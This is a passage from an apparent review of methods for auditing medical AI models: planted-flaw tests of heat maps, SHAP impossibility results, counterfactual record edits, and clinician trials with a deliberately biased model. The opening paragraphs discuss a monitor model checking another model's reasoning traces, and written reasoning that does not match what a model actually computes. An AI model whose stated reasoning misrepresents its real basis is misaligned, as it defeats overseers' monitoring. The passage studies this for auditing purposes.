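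Another model can do some of this checking. Linzmayer and Elhadad gave a small model guidance on what to look for in gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces. It caught 78% of the misled decisions and raised false alarms on 5% of the clean ones. The best result from visible answers alone was 32%. The researchers developed the guidance on the same data, so both figures are probably optimistic. A persuasive rationale can also mislead the checker. In *Med-StepBench* (2026), models had to spot false statements about scans, and adding a clinician's rationale cut the share one model caught from 96% to 74%.

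An auditor can learn more from a model's written steps when the model cannot do the task without them. Linzmayer and Elhadad cite earlier experiments in which monitors worked well on tasks where the misbehaviour had to appear in the written reasoning. A long dose calculation might be such a task, since the model may need to write down the patient's weight, kidney function and intermediate results. Even then, the written steps may not match the values the model uses. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculated one side of a triangle as 16 and then used the correct value, 13, without comment. An auditor can test a dose calculation by changing an intermediate result and checking whether the final dose changes with it. Written steps are much less useful for auditing on exam questions that the model answers equally well without any reasoning.

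A rationale that passes these checks shows that its facts are right and that there is a reasonable argument for the advice. It doesn't show that the model would have given different advice if those facts had been different, or that details left out of the rationale had no influence. For example, a model might recommend home care for an asthmatic with pneumonia and correctly cite her age, normal blood pressure and steady breathing. It could give the same explanation whether or not her asthma had lowered its estimate of her risk.

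## Testing an explanation method on a model with a planted flaw

If an explanation shows nothing alarming, either the model is sound or the method has missed a flaw. Nobody can tell which without already knowing what the model relies on. Researchers therefore train models with a planted flaw, a shortcut they have chosen, and check whether an explanation method exposes it. This is a harder test than randomising a network's weights, which shows only whether a heat map depends on what the network learned.

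### Planting the flaw and confirming it

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used a procedure that an auditor can copy:

1. Choose an artefact with no bearing on the diagnosis, such as a hospital's tag, and add it to all the training images of one class.
2. Train a model on these images.
3. Take clean images that the model assigns to other classes, add the artefact, and count how many the model now assigns to the chosen class.
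4. Train a clean twin of the same design on the unaltered images, and confirm that adding the artefact hardly changes its predictions.
5. Run the explanation method on both models and see whether the results differ.

Step 3 is necessary because a model doesn't always learn to use an artefact, even one that predicts the class perfectly. It gives the model's spurious score:

spurious score = P(prediction with the artefact = chosen class | prediction without it = another class)

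Suppose a network assigns 1,000 untagged X-rays to other classes, and adding the tag moves 900 of them into the chosen class. The network's spurious score is then 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as flawed if it scored above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every artefact in the study.

To plant a flaw, an auditor needs the training data and the means to retrain the model, which a hospital buying a finished product may not have. The procedure also tests the explanation method on a stand-in rather than the model used in patient care. If the method misses the stand-in's reliance on an obvious tag, then finding no flaw in the real model is little evidence that it has none.

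### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues mainly used 12,282 hand X-rays, from which the networks learned to sort children into five stages of development. They also used photographs of ten dog breeds and 5,778 knee X-rays graded for arthritis. They planted three artefacts: a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, the artefact marked the pre-puberty class.

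The study tested four attribution methods: plain gradient maps, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients for 50 noisy copies of an image, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back through the network. The study also covered TCAV, the test for named concepts, and influence functions, which rank training cases.

To compare heat maps, the researchers used a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The averages for the tag on hand X-rays were:

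| Measure | What it compares | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw | Flawed model's map of a tagged image, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown flaw | Flawed and clean models' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Clean model's map of a tagged image, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

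A high value is good on the known-flaw measure and bad on the other two. The known-flaw measure represents an auditor who already suspects the tag and examines tagged images, while the unknown-flaw measure represents one who has only ordinary images and hopes to notice something odd.

The maps were fairly good at highlighting the tag for an auditor who suspects it. But the clean model's maps also resembled the ideal map, although the tag hardly affected that model's predictions. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map resembled the ideal more closely for the clean model (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). Colour on a tag therefore justifies testing whether the model uses the tag, but doesn't prove that it does.

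Blur was much harder to detect. The known-flaw values on hand X-rays fell to between 0.13 and 0.21, so suspecting the blur in advance hardly helped. However, the size of this failure is uncertain because another table in the paper's appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but not the blur. The researchers also ran TCAV using only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and finger joints. The scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between the flawed and clean models, but this is only weak evidence that they were the same. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps.

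With influence functions, the result depended on which image the auditor chose. For a tagged image, the flawed model's most influential training cases included more tagged ones, which an auditor might notice. A common way to judge whether such rankings make sense is to measure the share of top-ranked cases that come from the patient's own class. But that share was higher for the flawed model, so an auditor who relied on it would have preferred that model.

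### Two hundred people judge a dog-breed model

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts and left the others unwarned. The median answers were:

| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
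|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the median rating for the flawed model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. With influence functions, the median was 3 in every condition, so this method did not help people tell the models apart. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rated the flawed model below the middle of the scale, with a median of 2.

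Some of the one-point differences in this table may be noise, because the median was higher for the flawed model than for the clean one among participants who received a warning but no explanation. The task was also much easier to understand than a clinical one, since most people know what a beagle looks like.

### Whether the heat maps really failed

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective when the user does not know the flaw in advance. The study with participants supports this, but the heat-map similarity values for unknown flaws fit it less well. Three of the four methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so their maps for the flawed and clean models were quite different even on images without a tag. The same three methods scored 0.32 to 0.35 on the knee X-rays. Only Guided Backpropagation produced similar maps for the two models.

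A difference between the flawed and clean models' maps may not help an auditor, who normally has no clean model for comparison. A slightly unusual pattern over the wrist would not suggest that the model relies on a hospital's tag. The difference may also have nothing to do with the flaw, because two clean networks trained from different random weights can produce different maps too. The researchers trained five networks for each condition but do not report how similar the clean networks' maps were to one another, so a value of 0.37 is hard to interpret.

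Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied with a test that accounts for this variation. For each artefact they trained 100 flawed networks and 100 clean ones. They then trained a separate classifier to judge from a single explanation whether it came from a flawed network, using 70 networks of each kind for training and the other 30 for testing. The method's score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is chance:

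EDS = share of explanations from new networks that the classifier labels correctly as "flawed" or "clean"

They also criticised the earlier similarity measures. In one of their experiments, heat maps of noise scored 0.965 on the known-flaw measure, just below the 1.000 of a perfect method. Their own measure gave the noise 0.512. This criticism may not fully apply to the original study, because Adebayo and colleagues report almost zero similarity between two random images. The two groups probably scaled their images differently before computing the index.

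The researchers used images of simple computer-generated shapes and planted a small square, a stripe or noise as the artefact. The classifier beat chance with all three real methods. With Integrated Gradients, its accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.83 on flat shapes and at least 0.98 on three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, it was almost as accurate for images that had no artefact and came from an unaffected class, even though the researchers could see no obvious sign of the flaw in those heat maps.

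Explanations can therefore contain information about a flaw that people cannot see. But the classifier had trained on explanations from 70 networks with the same flaw it later had to detect, whereas a person looking at the maps would not know the flaw. Each score covers a single artefact, so the results do not show whether a classifier trained on stripes would recognise a network that relied on a square. An auditor would need that ability to detect an unknown shortcut. The shapes are also far simpler than any X-ray.

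### Artefacts on chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart and added an artefact (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area) to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive X-rays. The test images contained the artefact in the same proportion. AUC rose with the share of altered images and came close to 1 when every positive image had the artefact, so the usual test gave higher scores to models with the flaw.

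They measured how much of the artefact each method highlighted:

sensitivity = (artefact pixels among the 10% with the highest attributions) / (all artefact pixels)

A map that ranked the pixels at random would score about 0.1. SHAP did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the lines. It assigns attributions to whole patches of the image, and a patch can cover a small tag completely. Only Attri-Net, a classifier designed to base its predictions on maps that people can inspect, showed the lines legibly. Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking existing black-box models.

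Guided Backpropagation had similar sensitivity whether or not the training images had contained the artefact. This is weaker evidence of false alarms than it appears, because Sun and colleagues included only images whose prediction flipped when they added the artefact, even for networks trained on clean images. The artefact did affect the clean networks in those cases, so a faithful map should have highlighted it, and their assumption that the ideal sensitivity for a clean network is 0 seems wrong.

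The same method had the best known-flaw value in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, which suggests that rankings of explanation methods depend heavily on the artefact and the measure. The two studies do not otherwise conflict. Sun and colleagues needed the artefact's position to calculate sensitivity, so they tested whether a map highlights an already known flaw.

### Automated searches for shortcuts

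If people find only the shortcuts they suspect, a program might be able to propose others. One long-standing method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), computes a heat map for every image in a data set and groups the maps that look alike. A person then examines each group for signs of a shortcut. One way to measure the similarity of two maps, hᵢ and hⱼ, is

similarity = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ controls how quickly similarity falls as the maps diverge.

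*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested this method under hard but realistic conditions. Most of the data sets had only 1,000 images, and in some versions the shortcut matched the label in 98% of images. One task was to detect breast cancer in tissue slides from two hospitals whose slides differed in colour. The network correctly classified 99% of the validation images but only 55% of test images in which hospital and cancer were unrelated.

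SpRAy worked well only on a synthetic data set in which the brightness of the background was the shortcut. In photographs of faces, the shortcut was a bold watermark, which usually meant that the person was smiling. Ten of the 1,000 images showed an unsmiling person with a bold watermark, but SpRAy put 30 images in that group, and only six of them belonged there. When the shortcut was a person's sex and the task was to recognise blond hair, SpRAy found no usable groups.

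Fully automatic grouping almost never worked. Delzer and Bender usually had to try many settings and then draw the groups by hand on a plot. They doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have done the same. Clear-looking heat maps did not always produce good groups, and on the synthetic data, poor-looking ones often did.

In the tissue slides, SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a black bar across the picture instead of by colour, the shortcut that caused most of the harm. The bar appeared on a few slides from one hospital, all of them cancer-free. Delzer and Bender treat the bar as a distraction, but an auditor would want to know about it because a network could learn that it means "healthy".

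Another approach divides images into segments and tests each kind of segment as a possible concept. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step on their planted flaws, it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images and failed to isolate the stripes or the blur.

Automated searches are easier with text, because a program can add or remove a phrase and run the classifier again. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes a search of radiology notes that found a shortcut nobody had planted, a link between the phrase "chest examination" and the label "no finding". Notes on healthy patients often mention the examination as normal, while notes on sick patients name the disease. Adding the phrase to every note raised the classifier's recall for "no finding" by 2.1% and lowered its recall for "finding" by 2.2%. The classifier also gave the label "no finding" to a sentence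 stating that both the examination and the X-ray had found disease.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the whole sequence for text classifiers, though not medical ones:

1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that checks for the pattern.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.
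3. A language model edits the pattern out of real examples while keeping their meaning, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's prediction moves.

On a task about whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, this procedure confirmed nine of ten patterns in a classifier called BERT, but only six in RoBERTa, a similar classifier trained on the same data. On a sentiment task it confirmed none. A model may therefore not use a pattern found in its training data, and two models trained on the same data can differ in which patterns they use. The inference that the pneumonia network had learned the asthma rule calls for the same caution.

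The search can only find patterns that the language model proposes and that a short program can detect. The editing step is also much harder for X-rays, where it can mean convincingly removing a chest tube rather than deleting a word.

### Subtle, natural and overlapping flaws

Planted flaws are usually strong. A spurious score above 0.85 means that the artefact nearly always overrides the rest of the image, whereas the phrase in the radiology notes changed recall by only about 2%. The spurious score also counts only predictions that change class. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on two X-rays in their COVID-19 study, both patients' scores moved a long way but neither crossed 50%, so with a 50% threshold neither swap would count towards a spurious score.

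Most planted flaws are separate objects with sharp edges, which heat maps can show easily. Achara and colleagues planted a more natural flaw by choosing which X-rays to train on. In their training set for fluid around the lungs, 90% of the positive images came from women and 90% of the negative ones from men. Accuracy differed by 37 or 41 percentage points between the best and worst groups of patients, depending on the type of network, compared with 10 or 12 after balanced training. On the heat maps, the likely shortcut was concentrated around the breast shadow and the area below the lungs.

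This kind of flaw is harder to confirm because an auditor can paste a tag onto an X-ray but cannot change only the patient's sex. Achara and colleagues masked the regions that their maps had linked to the shortcut, but across their data sets this sometimes narrowed the gap between groups and sometimes widened it. They do not consider the tests conclusive.

A real model may also have several shortcuts at once. The "clean" networks in these experiments were free only of the planted artefacts. A network trained on ordinary hand X-rays could still rely on the exposure or the type of scanner, and a map that correctly showed this would look like an error. In a flawed network, one strong artefact may leave weaker shortcuts with little influence, so the test would not show whether the method can find them.

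Most of this evidence comes from images, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that the findings may not extend to other kinds of data. But an auditor could plant something like the asthma rule in patient records, for example by copying the pneumonia data, adding each patient's month of birth, and changing most of the deaths among patients born in March to survivals. A model trained on this copy should predict a lower risk of death for patients born in March. The auditor could confirm this by changing the month for individual patients and checking whether the prediction changes, then give the explanations to a colleague who does not know what to look for. About one patient in 12 is born in March, so a method that failed to reveal this pattern would be a poor choice for finding one that affects only pregnant women.

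## What attribution scores cannot rule out, and how to test the model directly

Planting a flaw in a model tests one explanation method on one shortcut. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a whole family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing on some simple questions about a model, such as whether its output would rise or fall if a feature increased. The proof concerns the worst case, so its practical importance depends on how trained models behave. The same questions are often easy to answer by changing the feature and running the model again.

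### Two models with the same attribution

The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction for the baseline. (SHAP's inventors call this local accuracy.)
- Linearity: attributions add up when models do. If a risk score is one function of creatinine plus another of age, creatinine gets the attribution that its own function would have given it.

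Both sound harmless. With a single feature, completeness alone determines the attribution:

φ = f(patient's value) − f(baseline value)

Suppose the patient's value is 5 and the baseline is 0. Model A outputs x/5, and model B joins the four points in the table with straight lines:

| Value of the feature | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Model B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

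Both models output 1 for this patient, and the feature has an attribution of 1 in both. But increasing the feature's value to 6 raises A's output to 1.2 and lowers B's to 0.5. A doctor who saw only the prediction and the attribution could not tell whether the increase would raise or lower the output.

This is enough to show what "no better than random guessing" means. Suppose a user who sees these two numbers concludes, with probability q, that the output falls when the feature rises. Sensitivity here is the lowest chance of concluding "falls" among all the models whose output does fall, so model B limits it to q. Specificity is the lowest chance of concluding "does not fall" among all the other models, so model A limits it to 1 − q. Therefore

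specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing "falls" 30% of the time without looking at the explanation gives a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%, which is exactly on this limit. If a user's rule is right at least 90% of the time for every falling model, it is right at most 10% of the time for some non-falling model.

The argument extends to many features and a baseline population under two assumptions. First, the class of models must include models that behave in a chosen way near the patient and vary freely elsewhere, as moderately large neural networks can. Second, part of the baseline population must lie outside the region the user is asking about. Adjusting the model's output outside that region can then give a rising model and a falling model the same average, and therefore the same attribution.

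### A zero that hides a strong effect

An attribution of zero also doesn't show that a model ignores the feature. Suppose model C outputs 0 when the feature is 0, 2 when it is 4, 0 when it is 5 and −2 when it is 6, again with straight lines between these points. The attribution at 5 is 0 − 0 = 0, the same as for a model that ignores the feature. Yet near the patient's value, C's output falls by 2 for each unit increase in the feature, ten times as steeply as A's rises.

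Asthma is a yes/no entry, so there is no room for a curve to bend between its two values. Interactions with other features cause the same trouble. Suppose a model estimates these risks of death, the four groups are equally common, and SHAP fills in absent features independently:

| | Over 65 | 65 or under |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 12% | 12% |
| No asthma | 15% | 3% |

The average estimate is 10.5%. For an asthmatic over 65, adding asthma to the blank record first raises the estimate by 1.5 points, from 10.5% to 12%. Adding it after age lowers the estimate by 1.5 points, from 13.5% to 12%. The SHAP value for asthma is the average of these two changes, which is zero, and the value for age is +1.5 points. But changing this patient's age group would not alter the prediction, while removing the asthma would raise it to 15%. The SHAP values don't show that the model assigns older asthmatics a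 lower risk than other people their age.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example with the same structure, in which the only feature that matters for a prediction has a SHAP value of 0 and an irrelevant one has a value of 1/2. It also constructs misleading cases from continuous models whose slope has a fixed limit, so the problem can occur even when the model's output has no sudden jumps.

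### Whether trained models are this awkward

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. This matters because one can object that the theorem relies on models designed to make SHAP fail, which nobody deploys. The paper itself calls the theorem unsurprising, since a linear summary cannot capture a highly non-linear model.

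Model B isn't especially unusual either, since its rise, peak and fall resemble the creatinine curve in the Boston intensive-care records. A patient on the falling side of such a curve can still have a higher predicted risk than the average patient, so creatinine gets a positive attribution. The doctor sees that creatinine raises the predicted risk, but can't tell from the screen that the model would predict a *lower* risk if the patient's kidneys got worse.

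In that case, SHAP correctly measures how far the patient's creatinine moves the prediction from the average. The error comes from reading this as the effect of a further change in creatinine. An auditor who plotted the SHAP values of many patients against their creatinine would see the peak and the fall. The theorem is therefore most damaging when doctors see these scores one patient at a time, as they normally would.

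Bilodeau and colleagues point out that explanation methods have also failed many times in practice, but there is little direct evidence of how often trained medical models cause this particular problem. *Signal or noise?* compared attribution maps from electrocardiogram classifiers trained on the same data from different random starting points. All the networks performed well, but the correlation between their maps averaged only 0.52, and 0.57 for the simple task of recognising a normal heart rhythm. The maps may be unreliable, or the networks may have reached similar accuracy in different ways, in which case faithful maps should differ.

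Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what somebody learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. They start with all the models that the user considers possible and that give the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also produce the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, measured by how well its members can fit random labels (the Rademacher complexity, R):

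R(models with this prediction and this explanation) < R(models with this prediction)

By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth and informative about trees whose depth has a known limit. Every real tree has finite depth, so the negative result is less alarming than it looks. But the positive result is also weak, because "informative" means only that the set got less complex, perhaps by very little, and the user may still be unable to answer the question about asthma.

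Attaching a guarantee to the explanation is more useful. Model B's gradient at 5 is −0.5, which has the right sign but could hold only for tiny changes. If the developer adds that the slope stays the same for all values between 4 and 6, the doctor can work out what happens at 5.5. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients with such a stability guarantee are informative about any differentiable model with a limit on its slope. The auditor still has to test the model to establish that the guarantee is true.

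### Changing the record and running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding exactly what one wants to know, then querying the model repeatedly. For the asthma rule, an auditor could:

1. Draw 300 records at random from patients without asthma.
2. Decide how large a fall in predicted risk would count, for example half a percentage point.
3. Change asthma from "no" to "yes" in each record and leave the rest alone.
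4. Run the model on both versions and count the falls.

This is the operation behind an individual conditional expectation curve, with a count in place of a plot. Suppose the auditor finds no falls. If a share p of all such patients would show one, the chance of drawing 300 who do not is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

When none of the predictions fall, the upper bound on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of records, or 1% for 300 records. If two of the 300 predictions had fallen, the bound would be about 2.1%. These figures hold for patients like those in the sample. If a hospital used the model for 10,000 patients, a rate of 1% would still affect 100 of them.

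The bound is much weaker for small groups. If 15 of the 300 patients are pregnant and none of their predictions falls, the upper bound for pregnant patients is 18%. To lower that bound to 1%, the auditor needs about 300 pregnant patients. Testing many features weakens the bounds too. If the auditor tests 46 features on 300 records each and wants 95% confidence that all the bounds are correct, the upper bound for each feature rises to about 2.3%.

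Sampling may be unnecessary when the model is fast. Making one change to each of the 46 variables in all 14,199 pneumonia records takes about 650,000 predictions, or 11 minutes at 1,000 predictions a second. At the same speed, changing every pair of variables together takes four hours, and changing every triple takes two and a half days. Testing every record leaves no sampling error for those patients, although patients at another hospital may differ.

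The approach does not scale much further, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary at once. With ten possible values for each of 46 variables, there are 10⁴⁶ combinations.

Direct queries, like shuffling and partial dependence, can create impossible patients, such as pregnant men. The auditor can restrict each change to patients for whom it is plausible, but this leaves a smaller sample.

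Testing correlated variables one at a time can falsely reassure an auditor. If a model lowers its risk estimate only when asthma and an inhaler are both recorded, changing either entry alone for a patient with neither has no effect. The auditor should also change related entries together, so that the altered record describes a believable asthmatic, with an inhaler, a lung-clinic visit and perhaps a steroid prescription. A doctor has to identify which entries belong together.

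A program can also look for patterns nobody listed by checking every named column, so it would probably have found the chest-pain effect, which nobody on the pneumonia project had reason to suspect. But it cannot check every threshold and combination, and a doctor would have to sort through the thousands of falls in predicted risk it reported. Most would be harmless, since a normal temperature, for example, should lower the estimate.

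### Other hospitals and smaller groups

A model can be tested on patients from elsewhere without a list of suspected patterns. If it relies on a local pattern, its accuracy should drop, as it did for the COVID-19 detectors that used X-ray markers. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes several such failures. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, went into use based on its developer's internal tests and did substantially worse when outsiders tested it.

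A model can score well on old records from several hospitals and still do poorly in real use. Reinke and colleagues also describe Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which was highly accurate on stored images. It had problems in clinics because of the conditions in which staff took the pictures and the number of patients they had to see. Systems that highlight polyps during colonoscopy had also scored well on detection, but in a randomised trial in ordinary practice, one of them lengthened the procedure without helping doctors find more clinically important growths.

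Averages can also hide poor performance. In a surgical video example from Reinke and colleagues, the mean score over all frames conceals much poorer performance in the two most important phases of the operation. An average over patients can hide poor performance in a small group in the same way. If a model detects 90% of cases in most people but only 60% in a group that makes up 5% of cases, its overall detection rate is 88.5%, which few people would question.

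Auditors usually divide patients by age, sex or ethnicity, but dividing them by the care they received would reveal more about the asthma problem. In the invented figures from the beginning, 9.1% of asthmatics died overall, but 30% of those without intensive care did. Of 1,000 asthmatics, 50 would not have received intensive care, and 15 of those 50 would have died. A model that gives every asthmatic a 9.1% risk would predict about five deaths in this group.

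This check can be falsely reassuring, because doctors chose which patients went without intensive care. If they withheld it only from the mildest cases, few of those 50 patients would have died and the model would look accurate. Adjusting for recorded severity helps, but doctors also act on things they don't record.

An auditor who suspects a particular shortcut can build a test set in which that shortcut no longer works. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) describes tests in which a correlation from the training data is reversed. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in about 100,000 chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the possible shortcut. Suppose that sex matches the diagnosis in 90% of the training images. A network that uses only sex will be right on 90% of similar test images, 50% when sex and diagnosis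 are unrelated, and 10% when the correlation is reversed. A network that detects the fluid itself should do about equally well on all three. Müller and Berens found that how much networks relied on the shortcut depended on how strong the correlation had been in training.

### Removing and inserting nodules in lung scans

Controlled changes are harder to make in images than in records, but generators can now make them in three-dimensional scans. In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) examined Sybil, a network that estimates a person's six-year risk of lung cancer from a single CT scan. Sybil is a demanding test case because its developers and others had already validated it extensively on several populations, using both past and newly collected data.

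The audit changed the scans in two ways. In the removal test, a diffusion model erased a nodule (a small lump in the lung) and filled the gap with healthy-looking tissue. The researchers did this for every combination of a patient's nodules, so a patient with five nodules had 32 versions of the scan. They then fitted a simple formula to Sybil's output in log-odds:

f ≈ μ + Σᵢ φᵢ nᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ φᵢⱼ nᵢ nⱼ

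Here nᵢ is 1 if nodule i is present and 0 otherwise, μ is the output for the scan without any nodules, φᵢ is the effect of nodule i alone, and φᵢⱼ is the extra effect of nodules i and j together. The coefficients are a version of Shapley values. Because the scan has a handful of nodules rather than millions of pixels, the researchers could test every combination and measure how well the formula fitted. They report that Sybil roughly follows it.

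In the insertion test, they transplanted a nodule of known malignancy from another patient's scan and recorded the change:

effect at location c = f(scan with the nodule at c) − f(original scan)

Repeating this across the lung shows whether the same nodule counts for more in some places than in others.

Sybil often behaved like an expert radiologist and distinguished malignant nodules from benign ones. But it also responded to artefacts with no clinical justification, to a degree the researchers call dangerous. Its sensitivity to a nodule also had a radial bias, meaning that it varied with the nodule's distance from the centre. The earlier validation studies had measured how well Sybil's predictions matched outcomes, and had not exposed either fault.

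The result depends on the altered scans being realistic. Two radiologists examined 40 small blocks of lung tissue, half real and half with a nodule removed, and told them apart with 57% accuracy, which is not statistically different from guessing. With so few blocks, though, a true accuracy of 65% would also fit the data. Radiologists may also miss traces left by the generator that a network detects. A sensible control is to have the generator redraw a patch of *healthy* tissue and confirm that the risk score does not change.

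### Models that agree on every available patient

Oh and Jin (2026) point out in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that accuracy tests compare the model's predictions with outcomes, while faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither test checks whether the model reaches its predictions in the way the disease produces its effects.

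Their central example has two models that read chest X-rays, one responding to signs of disease and the other to how the patient is positioned. Suppose position and disease go together perfectly in every population anybody can test. The two models then give identical predictions for every available patient, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Ordinary accuracy tests at another hospital would reveal the fault only if the link between position and disease broke there.

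A single X-ray of an ill patient positioned as healthy patients are would settle whether the model relies on signs of disease or on positioning. We assume the data contain no such patient, so a researcher has to create the case, perhaps by editing signs of disease into an X-ray while keeping the position fixed, or by finding a ward where staff position everybody the same way. A researcher can only plan either test after somebody has thought of positioning.

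A faithful explanation of the second model would show that it uses position, in the same form as an explanation of the first model would show that it uses cloudy lungs. Recognizing that position is a shortcut requires knowledge of medicine and of how the images were made. *Explainable AI needs formalization* explains that attribution methods can also give importance to variables that have nothing to do with the disease. Suppose a laboratory machine's readings drift, and another column in the data records the drift. A good model subtracts the drift from the reading, so SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give the drift some importance. These scores correctly describe the model, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude from them that the drift is a risk factor for the disease.

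Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model may not show how the disease works, because two models could match the disease's outcomes for every possible patient and still compute them by different internal steps. Building known causes into the model's design helps only because it adds outside medical knowledge, and it doesn't determine how the model carries out each step.

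They are writing about scientific discovery, and they accept that a reliable model can justify believing its predictions without any account of mechanism. Their argument still matters for clinical use, where the goal is prediction. It would matter little if a model matched outcomes for every possible patient under every kind of care, but the pneumonia models matched outcomes only under the care that doctors were already giving. The records covered 14,199 inpatients and included no asthmatics with pneumonia whom doctors had sent home, whose outcomes would have shown the difference. Using the model for triage would have created such patients.

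## Whether explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model

A doctor on a ward sees one prediction and at most one explanation of it, whereas an auditor can query the model thousands of times. Regulators have nevertheless encouraged developers to supply explanations, partly in the hope that they will help clinicians spot a model's mistakes. Several experiments have tested whether explanations help practising clinicians do this.

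### A trial with a deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a randomised trial with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read nine vignettes (written cases) of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two vignettes came without AI, to measure baseline accuracy, and six came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The trial randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to also see heat maps explaining them.

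The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the researchers built one of the biases. They trained a network to predict a patient's age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, so patients aged 80 or over got a high score. Clinicians had a fair chance of noticing the bias, because the heat map in the published example highlights the collarbones, chest bones and spine, where low bone density indicates age, rather than the lungs.

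Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The Hospitalist explains that accuracy here means the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments. The models changed it by the following number of percentage points (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
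| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Three patients with three possible diagnoses each make nine assessments, so the biased model caused about one extra mistake for every three patients.

Heat maps reduced this loss by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Because the interval includes zero, the trial does not show that the maps helped, though a benefit of seven points, more than 60% of the loss, would also fit the data. But the maps clearly did not solve the problem. A clinician who recognised the fault and ignored the model should have scored about 73%, and the group with heat maps probably scored at least 4.9 points below that.

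The maps also added 1.5 points when the model was sound. If clinicians had used the maps to detect the bias, the maps should have helped much more with the biased model, but they added only 2.3 points. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, though, which left little opportunity to notice a pattern. The clinicians also worked from case descriptions, so they could not examine the patients again or order another test.

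### Radiologists who followed good advice more often

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, found a clearer benefit. They asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. Everybody saw a model's score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to X-rays with and without lesions:

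balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of lesion X-rays judged correctly + share of clear X-rays judged correctly)

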